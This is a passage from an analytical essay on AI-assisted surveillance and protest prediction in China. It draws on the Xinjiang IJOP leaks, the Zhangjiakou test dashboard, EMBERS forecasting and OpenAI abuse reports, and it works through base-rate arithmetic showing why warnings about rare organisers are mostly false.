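The software replaces each identifier with the owner's identity number, collects every record with that number, and sorts the records by time to show the person's movements. To find the person's associates, it compares their file with other people's and counts how often two people appear in the same place at about the same time, call each other, or stay at the same hotel.

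The result depends on every lookup being right. Here the car is recorded in the friend's file, so the woman's own file has a gap between the station and the hotel. If her SIM card is registered in her son's name, his file places him at the station too. Counting shared sightings also makes two strangers who catch the same bus 20 times a month look closer than two friends who have dinner together once.

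*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 Chinese police handbook that sets out a system for giving each person a hash value, a short code computed from several identifiers, so that even someone without an identity number can have a file. NetAskari is the pen name of Marc Hofer, a German journalist who used to report from China. The handbook's screenshots, from police in Hunan province, show hotel check-ins, train and plane trips, calls and bank records on one system. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, documented by Human Rights Watch, is the most notorious example of police using data in this way.

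### The Zhangjiakou platform

In January 2026 Hofer opened an unprotected website and found his photograph, passport number and old Chinese phone number. The site was a police dashboard for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that hosted part of the 2022 Winter Olympics. The username and password were already filled in on the login page. He spent the day copying what he could. By May the site was gone.

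NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes a Chinese city's surveillance database with close to 12,000 entries, including records on more than 700 foreign residents. More than 300 entries were for foreign journalists, several of whom had never been to the city. Residents' files included hotel stays, hospital visits, petrol purchases and train journeys, including the seat. Hofer guesses that police track petrol purchases because protesters have set themselves on fire.

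The platform labelled some people "trackable" and held far more data on them. One was Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent of The Telegraph. The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance* reported that cameras had recorded her 78 times at a single intersection, as well as at supermarkets and subway stations. So many sightings at one intersection suggest that she passed it regularly, which would make it a good place for police to find her. The platform also had a graph of her associates. It drew such graphs from how often cameras recorded people together, according to Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*.

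Some of the data came from private businesses. The platform had photographs from the face-scanning ski-pass gates at a nearby resort and a list of the resort's Chinese and foreign visitors, with their names and passport details. Sharp Eyes aims to link private cameras to police files in this way, and Hofer had previously suspected that Western commentators were imagining such links.

But it was a test system. NetAskari says in *Sharp Eyes* that it had no live data feed, and every person had the same risk level of 63%, evidently a placeholder. Some of the reports had broken formatting. The New York Times linked the site to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells to police and patented a very similar system in 2023. The site's login history listed several police stations, but it is unclear whether officers ever used it in their work. The leak is strong evidence that somebody could get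 hold of real visa photographs, camera sightings and ski passes and put them in one file, but much weaker evidence that Zhangjiakou's police were following foreigners around in real time.

### Databases that don't connect

Files like Yan's are hard to produce for a whole population. When ChinaFile did its study, no single database held the country's surveillance data, and a system that tracked someone well could lose track of them when they entered another county. About 22,000 notices of awarded contracts listed more than 8,500 state and party bodies as buyers. Each bought its own equipment, often from different suppliers, and the Ministry of Public Security alone ran several databases that were not necessarily connected.

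Police still had trouble connecting camera systems after the Sharp Eyes deadline. In a 2026 tender, the Changning branch of the Shanghai police said that its newest video system could not take in cameras from outside the police and shared data poorly with the rest of the district government. Changning is in one of China's richest cities, so poorer counties are unlikely to be doing better. NetAskari found another test dashboard, apparently for Guizhou province, and judged in *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* that tracking people this closely might be realistic for chosen individuals but a real challenge for an entire city.

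Data collection has nonetheless improved. Hofer recalls that poorly trained officers used to enter data badly, and says automatic collection has since replaced much of this manual entry. When he reported from sensitive regions, plainclothes police were sometimes waiting for him at the station.

Joining records also makes them easier to steal. The Shijiachi residential complex kept the identity numbers, family details and party membership of 482 people on an unprotected server. Insiders across China sell personal records, sometimes for a few dollars a person. Russia's system has leaked too. Meduza's *He helped build the surveillance system the FSB uses* (2026) recounts how Ivan Kirsanov, a programmer at a company owned by SORM's main developer, Citadel, left the country in 2025 with an archive of technical documents.

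## Turning data into warnings: watchlists, risk scores and crowd forecasts

Police who have a file on everyone still have to decide whom to visit and which public places to watch. Software can narrow the choice by comparing new records with a list of names, a set of rules, or the events that came before earlier protests. Checkpoints in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, already use the simplest of these comparisons. The most ambitious, which would use a language model to predict what someone will do next, exist mainly in patents and research plans.

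### Matching passers-by to a watchlist

A watchlist is a list of people whom the police want to track or stop. At some Xinjiang checkpoints, the gates that check people's identity cards or faces also collect, without people's knowledge, the codes that identify their phones, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 study of a police app. A computer compares these identifiers with the watchlist. The app's code appears to contain three instructions for officers when somebody matches: collect information from them, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

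Card numbers and phone codes can be matched exactly, unlike faces, but they identify a card or phone rather than the person carrying it. Someone with a borrowed card would pass as its owner, so the app could also compare a person's face with the photograph on an identity card.

People often learn they are on a watchlist when an alarm goes off. After several weeks in police detention, a Xinjiang resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week. Then he set off an orange alarm as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. They told him they updated the list every day and that he should stay away from public places. After another alarm, at a checkpoint on the way back from a waterpark, he stopped going to internet cafés with his friend.

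Watchlists help a government track organisers it already knows, but not find people who hide their discontent, as many did before the revolutions Kuran studied. Some police forces therefore track whole categories of people. In 2023 Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reported that police in Songjiang, a Shanghai district with many universities, had sought automatic alerts on the movements of 26 "target populations". These included Uyghurs, staff of key universities, foreign journalists and families with abnormal electricity use. The police awarded the contract to a local company, then removed the notice after IPVM, a surveillance research firm, publicised the project. It is unclear whether the system ever ran.

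### Rules that flag unusual behaviour

Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) went further, flagging people because of their records even if they were on no list. A flag was an instruction to an officer to investigate. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the app through which officers received these instructions, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They had no password and did not connect to the central system, so they worked out what they could from the app's forms and menus.

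Government tenders show that the platform drew data from cameras, Wi-Fi sniffers, checkpoints and the visitor systems of housing complexes. Officials added more by hand during home visits, including people's blood type, height and car colour. Much of the system seems to have consisted of simple conditional rules that sent an officer to check one thing if a record showed another.

| Record | What triggered a flag | What the officer had to find out |
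|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | Someone other than the car's registered owner bought the fuel | Why the names did not match |
| Electricity meter | The household used an "unusual" amount of power | Whether it had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, or had no explanation |
| Identity card | The platform lost track of the card | Whether the owner was working elsewhere, studying, in hospital or in detention |
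| Border crossing | The person stayed abroad "for too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they knew there |
| A relative's file | The relative got a new phone number or left the country | Why, along with the person's own bank, car, internet tools and family |

The officer chose a reason from a menu and recorded whether the police should investigate further. The menu for missing identity cards included "subjected to political education", so the platform apparently did not always have a record of whom the state had already detained.

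The rule about relatives could greatly increase the work. If 100 people in a town got new phone numbers in a month and each had five relatives there, the rule would lead to up to 500 further visits. Changing numbers could also be dangerous. A police officer phoned the mother of a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, asked how long she had had her number, and accused her of lying when she answered. Frightened, the mother bought a SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

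These rules all measured how far someone had departed from what officials considered normal, not the chance of a protest. This makes some sense, since organisers who plan in secret may well turn off their phones or borrow a car. But most people who do these things have other reasons, so such rules produce many false alarms.

### From flag to detention

The best evidence of how many people the platform flagged is a leaked internal report by Xinjiang's Communist Party leadership, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform sent officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. Officials quickly detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", which meant detention camps, and putting 706 in criminal detention.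 They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and reported 5,508 whom they could not detain for the time being.

The Chinese government told The Guardian that the leaked documents, known as the China Cables, were "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the international consortium of journalists that published them. In the English translation, the totals for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the overall figure, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

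The bulletin's instructions suggest that the flags worked partly like a risk score. A person could have several tags, each with its own weight, and officials were to choose between surveillance, interrogation, "education" and criminal detention accordingly. Belonging to a group whose members had tags could lead to a harsher measure. It is unclear whether the central computer or officials added up the weights.

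A second leak gives the reasons for individual cases. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet of over 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture, detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, whom the platform had apparently flagged. One entry lists a woman's offence as "links to sensitive countries" and records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Other reasons included repeatedly switching off a phone, wearing a veil, being young and, in one man's case, not paying rent on his land.

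Officials listed terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these people had plotted or committed violence. About four in five of them were detained because a relative had downloaded or shared banned material or had been detained. There is fairly good evidence that the list is authentic, because Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names on it as close family. It covers only people detained in part of one prefecture, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people officials checked but did not detain.

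An official who had worked with the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the police and village committee at first took away anyone whom officers marked as suspicious. Places had arrest quotas, which officials filled with drunkards, street fighters and people they considered lazy. Later, the official said, tired officers seldom marked anyone. If the platform had lost track of a farmer, they asked whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, recorded that all was well.

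Both habits would have made the platform hard to improve. To learn which rules worked, its designers needed honest reports of what officers found on each visit, but quotas, and later exhaustion, influenced what officers reported.

Local governments in Xinjiang have since used the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose people they considered politically reliable for work in distant factories. A purchasing document from January 2020 shows that CETC, the state-owned company behind the platform, built a system of the same name for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with a large Muslim minority. It is unclear how officials there use it.

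### A patent for scoring petitioners

Rules like these have since appeared in proposals for other groups. The Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing has designed a risk-monitoring system for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to resolve a grievance. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, describes it in an analysis of recent patents.

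Cameras and noise sensors would watch the places where petitioners meet officials and warn police when they detected strong emotion. The system would also use "life observations", rating petitioners as high risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had no steady job for over a year, lacked social security, were homeless, or did not go out for seven days or more.

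Only the rule about comments concerns politics. The others mostly measure poverty and isolation, which may go with desperation but also with illness or bad luck. Petitioning can itself cause poverty and isolation, since people sometimes spend years on a case and may well lose a steady job as a result. The emotion sensors have a similar flaw. If a petitioner shouts because an official has just turned them away yet again, the system would record the shouting as a fact about the petitioner.

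Chinese institutions have filed patents for many such designs since the start of 2025. Songshan Laboratory, a state body in Henan province, proposed combining social media, government records and video to track "focus groups" that include migrant workers and people on parole. A patent shows what its inventors think the police might want, but it isn't evidence that any police force has bought the system. China Media Project treats full deployment as an open question.

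### Spotting a crowd or a banner

Cameras can also be used to detect events without identifying anyone. The Fujian Police Academy, which trains officers and answers to the provincial government, published a patent for such a system in December 2025. The system would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to detect abnormal build-ups of people that might become a "mass incident", the official term for protests, strikes, riots and similar unrest. It would alert the police as an incident began to develop. If it missed one, it would reanalyse the recordings to improve its detection.

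A busier street than usual may mean a protest, a concert or a shop sale. A machine-learning system needs recordings of many protests to tell these apart, and a government that prevents most protests has few. Sound might help, since chanting differs from traffic, but only once people have started to chant.

Banner detection is easier to define, and there is better evidence that it exists. Dahua, a large Chinese camera maker, launched software in 2021 that raises an alarm if someone holds a banner for a certain length of time. Dahua still offered the product in May 2023 and deleted references to it after IPVM asked for comment. Radio Free Asia could not establish which police forces use it, so its deployment is unconfirmed.

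These alarms leave the police little time. In Granovetter's square, a crowd detector would go off only after several people had joined in and others were deciding whether to follow. A banner detector would go off at the first protester, whose threshold is zero, and could bring officers before anyone else had seen much. It is therefore more useful for preventive repression, but only if the protester has a banner and an officer is close by.

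### Forecasting protests from text and news

Forecasts are meant to give days of warning instead of minutes. The best-documented system is EMBERS, an American program funded by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), it began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. It used tweets, news, blogs and Facebook event pages, along with exchange rates and figures for the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online. It produced about 40 warnings a day, each with a date, a city, the group likely to protest, the cause and a probability.

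Five separate programs made the predictions:

- One searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets that other users had not shared at least 20 times.
- Another fed daily counts of protest words into a statistical formula, with the exchange rate and Tor figures, to estimate the chance of unrest in a country.
- A third began with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found the words that tended to appear with them on Twitter, added those to the search and repeated the process until the list settled. This let it pick up new grievances.
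- The cascades program followed a topic from one Twitter user to the next, and used the size and duration of the chain to estimate the chance of a protest about it the following day.
- The baseline program ignored current events. If a combination of place, cause, group and weekday had occurred at least twice in three months, it predicted the same again.

A last step merged duplicate warnings and dropped those likely to be poor.

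MITRE, an independent research organisation, checked the warnings each month against protests reported in newspapers. It scored each matched warning out of four, with up to one point each for date, place, cause and group. The date score lost a seventh of a point for each day of error. If EMBERS predicted a teachers' march over pay in one city on 10 May, and the march took place on 12 May in another city in the same state, the warning would earn 0.71 for date, 0.67 for place (right country and state, wrong city), and 1 each for cause and group, for a total of 3.38.

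In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report in detail, the average score was 3.11. Precision, the share of warnings that matched a real protest, was 0.69. Recall, the share of protests that EMBERS had warned of, was 0.82. The average lead time was nearly nine days. Results varied considerably by country. In Brazil, EMBERS warned of every protest, but more than half of its warnings matched no protest. In Paraguay, all its warnings matched a protest, but it missed about a third of them.

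These figures make the system look better than it was. Under the basic rules, a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, which is easy in a country with frequent protests. MITRE also measured lead time to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened, so a warning issued on the morning of a march could count as a day early.

EMBERS beat a simple forecast based on how often protests had occurred in the past three months, which is a fairer test. It won by about 0.4 points out of four under the lenient rules and 1.0 under a stricter rule that the predicted place be within 300 kilometres of the protest. The simple forecast did about as well in quiet months, but EMBERS did better in months of major unrest, such as June 2013, when a rise in bus fares set off protests across Brazil and the warnings from EMBERS closely followed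 the increase in protests. A government would most want a forecast in such months, though following a wave of protests once it has begun is easier than predicting the first one.

Some of the best warnings came from organisers. Accuracy fell as lead time grew, then rose again, because sources such as Facebook event pages gave reliable details of protests planned well ahead. This reliance on organisers' announcements is a serious obstacle to using the method in a dictatorship. In the model by Andirin and colleagues, opponents of a strict regime don't announce protests that the regime would be willing to block, so a program searching for announcements would find few.

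Measuring accuracy would also be harder. The EMBERS team chose Latin America partly because it has many protests and newspapers that report them, which gave the software many examples to learn from. Where censors keep protests out of the news, the examples would have to come from police files, which local officials have reason to alter. An authoritarian government does have private data that EMBERS lacked, such as phone locations and intercepted messages. Whether that makes up for the loss of open announcements is unknown.

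*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) covers nearly four years of continuous operation, including missed forecasts and the ethics of the work. Newer proposals in China use data that does not depend on what people say in public. Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom, controlled by the state-owned operator China Telecom, filed a patent in June 2025 for predicting residents' behaviour and "social risks" from the location of their phones. A software company in Fujian proposed an early-warning system that looks for negative words in recordings collected from the authorities. No independent tester is known to have scored either system against real events, as MITRE did for EMBERS.

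### Profiling people with language models

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can classify, summarise and write text. Such a model could read a person's file and suggest what the entries mean together, even if nobody had written a rule for that combination. Several patents propose this. In August 2025 Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" in a system to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of people's personality traits, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The last category is so vague that what counted would depend on the model.

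The most direct evidence that a company has tried to build something similar comes from a large 2025 leak of internal documents from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) examine minutes and progress reports from the company's research teams. The researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of individuals considered "harmful", to anticipate what they would do next and with whom.

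This takes a lot of computing. If a city of a million people generated 2,000 words of log entries per person each day, a language model would have to read two billion words daily to go through the files once, before comparing anyone with anyone else. The chips best suited to this work are graphics processors (GPUs), and the United States banned exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the main manufacturer, then designed slower versions for the Chinese market, including the A800, but a second ban in October 2023 stopped those too.

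Geedge's 2024 documents mention "GPU limitations", and its researchers then turned towards knowledge graphs, which store facts as links, for example that a person owns a phone and that the phone was at an address. Software can follow these links with little computing power to find everyone who visited the address, but it retrieves connections already in the data and does not by itself infer what someone intends. The researchers also looked for ways to use the A800 GPUs they had more efficiently.

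Benson and Goldstein argue that export controls slowed the work. The documents support this, since the researchers themselves named the shortage. But the paper also argues for stricter controls, and a company might choose knowledge graphs anyway because they are cheaper and an officer can check every link. The leak ends in 2024. Washington has since approved exports of some more powerful chips to vetted Chinese customers, though Beijing blocked the orders to encourage domestic production, and models have become cheaper to run. Geedge's difficulties in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what is possible now. It is not known how accurate its predictions were or whether it ever sold them.

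### What users asked of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, which the company banned, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool to monitor foreign social media. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. One user also used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. For the analysis, the code mostly referred to a small model from Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download.

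OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two further cases. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" to find extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This would work as a watchlist, comparing transport bookings with police records to give early warning of people's journeys. The language model's only role was to help write the proposal.

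A third report, OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons" and send risk notifications. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

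These reports show what some people were trying to build but very little about what they finished. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body used the tools, and it can see only people who chose its American product, not those who run models on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, both Chinese. But that user was harassing and discrediting critics, not forecasting protests.

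### Searching camera footage by description

Language models are probably of more immediate use to police for searching data they already hold. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that DeepSeek's models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for targets such as a person in a green hoodie or a car that has behaved unusually in the past week. The models can also suggest where and when to send patrols. Police can run this kind of search with only a description, without the identity that a watchlist requires. After a small protest, officers could look for everyone who had carried a certain sign and then use facial recognition to identify them.

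Weber is describing what the software can do, which is weaker evidence than a record of police using it routinely. The essay also repeats the unreliable figure of 700 million cameras, so its larger claims need some caution. Its most striking passage is an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which a single AI system identifies everyone at a protest, blocks their travel and assigns them political instruction. The scenario is based on a real product, a city-management system that Lenovo introduced in March 2025, which can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang to try it first, and for now people there still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions.

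## How often the warnings are wrong

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people includes ten who would organise a protest, and the police have software that correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. The software checks every resident's file and flags, on average, 9.9 of the ten organisers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 residents, or about 10,000 people, so about 0.1% of the people it flags are organisers.

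The cause is the low base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a system is looking for. If b is the base rate, s the share of organisers that the software flags and f the share of everybody else that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Here b is 0.00001, so even with a small f, false positives (harmless people flagged as threats) far outnumber the ten organisers. Raising s to 100% would make almost no difference. Cutting f to 0.01%, with s still at 99%, would reduce the false positives from about 10,000 to 100, and about 9% of flags would then be correct. For half of them to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one mistake per 100,000 people. A vendor's figure for overall accuracy means little, because software that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999% of this city.

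The police can also raise b by searching a smaller group. Suppose they run the 99% system on a list of 1,000 people who have protested or petitioned before, five of whom are organisers. It flags nearly all five and about ten others, so about a third of its flags are correct. But this search cannot find the city's other five organisers, who are not on the list.

A second check also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another 99% accurate system, run on the roughly 10,010 people already flagged, would leave about 100 false positives and 9.8 organisers. In practice the mistakes would often overlap. For example, both systems would probably flag a nurse who works nights, switches off her phone during the day and uses electricity at odd hours.

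These figures are all illustrative, because no outsider has measured how well any police system identifies organisers. False warnings are a much smaller problem for forecasts about places. In a country with frequent protests, a given place is far more likely to see a crowd than a given person is to be an organiser, which is partly why EMBERS, the American forecasting program, was right more often than not.

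### Where to set the cutoff

This kind of software usually gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos and political scientist Jie Lian argue that this "calibration dilemma" leaves the regime no safe choice, because a high cutoff misses real threats and a low one turns harmless people against the government.

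To see the size of the trade-off, suppose that scores in the city follow two bell curves of equal width, one for organisers and one for everybody else, far enough apart that one cutoff gives the 99% results above. Moving the cutoff, with the same software, gives these results:

| Others flagged, as a share | Others flagged | Organisers flagged, out of 10 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
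| 10% | 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.4 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.2 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 6.5 | 39% |

With a strict enough cutoff, the flags become fairly reliable, but the police miss three or four out of every ten organisers. This probably overstates the software's accuracy, because real cities contain more odd but harmless people than a bell curve allows for, and many of them would rank near the top of the list.

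Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to shift abruptly from one threshold to another, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a colour that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. Some people were quarantined without a clear explanation or a workable appeal, and in December 2022, after protests in many cities, the government abruptly dropped most of its controls. The example is weaker than it looks, because officials designed the code to track infection rather than dissent, and the controls were also hurting the economy. Henan officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest, but that was deliberate misuse against people the officials had already identified.

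Having people check the flags prevents some mistakes but creates a backlog. If an officer needs an hour per file, the 10,010 files from a single pass through one city would take one officer about five years of working time. Reviewers can go faster by looking less closely. According to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, frontline censors at Chinese internet companies checked about 10,000 items a day, and the people monitoring them checked about 50,000. Over an eight-hour day, that is roughly three seconds per item for the censors and just over half a second for their monitors. A file of someone's movements takes longer to read than a post, so police reviewers working at close to that speed would presumably approve whatever the software suggested. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which examines six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, lists weak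 compliance by users among the things that make human oversight worthless.

The software also goes out of date. It learns from past behaviour, and people who work out what triggers it will change their routes, slang or apps. If half the organisers started leaving their phones at home, the software might flag only five of the ten. It would still flag the same 10,000 harmless people, so the police would have about as much work as before and no obvious sign that they were missing more organisers.

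Warnings can also be wrong because officials distort the data they supply. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have reason to hide incidents when the leadership demands stability and to inflate threats when it demands vigilance. Arrest quotas in Xinjiang encouraged officials to inflate threats. Companies selling the software also have reason to overstate its reliability.

Even honest officials would struggle to know whether a flag was right once they had acted on it. If the police detain a flagged woman and no protest follows, they cannot tell whether they stopped an organiser or locked up a bystander. If they record her as a threat, her case will count as a correct flag when the software is next trained. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell expects such self-reinforcing errors to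 be worse in autocracies, which have fewer critics to correct them.

### What censorship does to the training data

Software that recognises dissent has to learn from examples of it, but people who fear punishment produce few. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested the idea on censorship. As Farrell describes the 2023 draft, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to judge how politically sensitive a post is. Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, especially during political crises. This is what one would expect from Kuran's account of hidden discontent. In a crisis, people who have been careful for years start writing what they think,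 and the software has been trained on few posts like theirs.

Yang then tried to fix the model with more data from the censored platform, but this barely helped because the data came from the same cautious people. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's censors do not control, improved accuracy significantly. Free discussion on foreign platforms can therefore help a government censor its own.

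An earlier study by Yang and the political scientist Molly Roberts, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), shows that the source of a model's training text affects its output. They trained some models on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and others on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, and the two groups labelled some of the same news headlines differently.

The work on Weibo is the best evidence for the data problem, and the *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted it, according to Purdue University, where Yang teaches. It applies less directly to predicting who will organise a protest, because the police also have records that are harder to falsify than opinions. But they would still have few examples of organisers to learn from.

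Language models may have eased the problem since Yang's 2023 draft. Text from many countries includes a great deal of open criticism of the Chinese government, so a model trained on it starts with some of the data that Yang had to add. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law doubts that this is enough. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he argues that people inside China write about politics differently, with puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. He advises dissidents abroad to write plainly, so that censors have fewer codes to learn from. Yang's result suggests that this advice could backfire, because plain criticism is what the Chinese data lacks.

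A system can also be useful even when it judges posts badly. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but concluded that its main strength was sorting content and profiling users on a large scale.

### When wrong guesses are cheap

Because organisers are rare, most flags are wrong, but the police may still have reason to act on them. In the first example, visiting everyone the software flags takes about 10,010 visits and reaches 9.9 organisers, or about 1,010 visits for each one. The regime gains from acting on every flag if stopping an organiser is worth more to it than the effort of 1,010 visits.

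In China these visits may take little work. If each grid worker looks after 200 families of three, this city has about 1,670 grid workers, and 10,010 visits come to six each. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, stress how much China's control depends on its dense network of neighbourhood committees and local officials. Some authorities tolerate far more harmful mistakes than a wasted visit, as Xinjiang's officials did when they detained most of the people their platform had flagged. Similarly, in the model by Titova and colleagues, once repression is a small enough burden on the regime, it represses every organised activist and conceals the repression.

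The first visits find organisers at a much higher rate than the last, which the average of 1,010 visits per organiser doesn't show. With the bell curves above, the 17 or so people with the highest scores would include six or seven organisers. Lowering the cutoff so that it flags 1% of other people, up from 0.1%, adds 9,000 visits and finds about half an organiser more, or more than 18,000 visits for each additional organiser. The police would do better to rank residents by score and visit them from the top down until they run out of officers. They then don't need to choose a fixed cutoff, which makes the calibration dilemma much less severe. They will still miss any organiser who ranks below the last person they have time to visit.

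Wrong visits may also anger people into protesting. If one in every thousand people wrongly visited went on to organise a protest, 10,000 wrong visits would create ten organisers, about as many as the police visits stopped. Nobody knows the real rate, but it is presumably much lower after a polite chat on the doorstep than after a night in a cell.

Known suspects are easier to identify, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept. AI is good at confirming who someone is when the police already have a name and a photograph, but much worse at picking strangers out of millions. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* reports that Russian authorities used Sfera, Moscow's facial recognition system, to find past protesters and arrest them before planned actions. Like any watchlist, this misses people who have never protested before.

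Even a system that is usually wrong can frighten people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because the software might be watching, regardless of what it can do. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) notes that people who silence themselves give the authority an implicit form of control.

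Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, citing research that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it err. But someone can lose faith in the software and still fear a visit from the police. The base rate does not make organising safer either. In the imaginary city, a woman planning a march has a 99% chance of being flagged if she goes ahead and a 1% chance if she stays at home, even though 99.9% of the other flags are wrong. Errors would weaken this deterrent only if they became so common that staying at home offered little protection.

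### What better AI could fix

The false-positive rate, f, depends on the software and the data, and cutting it a hundredfold raises the share of correct flags from 0.1% to 9%. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is therefore too strong, although the formula stays the same.

The review queue is the part most likely to shrink. If each of the 10,010 flagged files ran to 20,000 words, a language model would have to read about 200 million words, far less than if it read the whole city's records every day. It could clear the nurse, because her file also shows her travelling to a hospital every evening. It might also recognise new slang from context before anyone had labelled examples of it.

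In the interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts suggests to the political scientist Rory Truex that AI could reduce a government's dependence on people with their own motives. Automated reports aren't padded to meet a quota, but officials still decide what to record after a visit. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, says in the same interview that language models also produce more text for governments to sort through, so how much work AI saves overall is unknown.

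Yang is more pessimistic about the data. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, he argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem, because its source is political. His own Twitter result shows that the right data can reduce the problem, but no data can show whether someone the police detained in advance would have protested.

The files kept on individuals also lack some of the information police want, because whether a person joins a protest depends on who else turns up, as in Granovetter's square.

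## Acting on a warning: visits, travel blocks, detention and concessions

After the software flags someone, an official still has to stop or dissuade them. China's Golden Shield, a national police data project that began in 1998, gave local police a list of residents they consider a threat to stability, along with records from ticket offices, hotels and internet cafés. Xu, citing a 2015 interview with a subdistrict official in Sichuan, reports that when a petitioner on the list books a train to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

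Local officials have their own reasons to act. Huan He's *Engagement without Resolution* (2025) reports that the number of "non-normal petitions" reaching higher levels of government is a hard target in officials' evaluations. A petitioner who reaches Beijing can therefore damage local officials' careers, whether or not the complaint is justified.

The New York Times' *An Invisible Cage* describes similar alerts for fraud victims who try to travel to Beijing to ask for their money. It also describes Zhang Yuqiao, 74, who wants compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. He used to reach Beijing by avoiding the main highways. To avoid setting off alerts, he now turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys several train tickets to places he isn't going. Switching off a phone can itself be risky, since officials in Xinjiang have listed doing so repeatedly as a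 reason for detaining someone.

### Who knocks on the door

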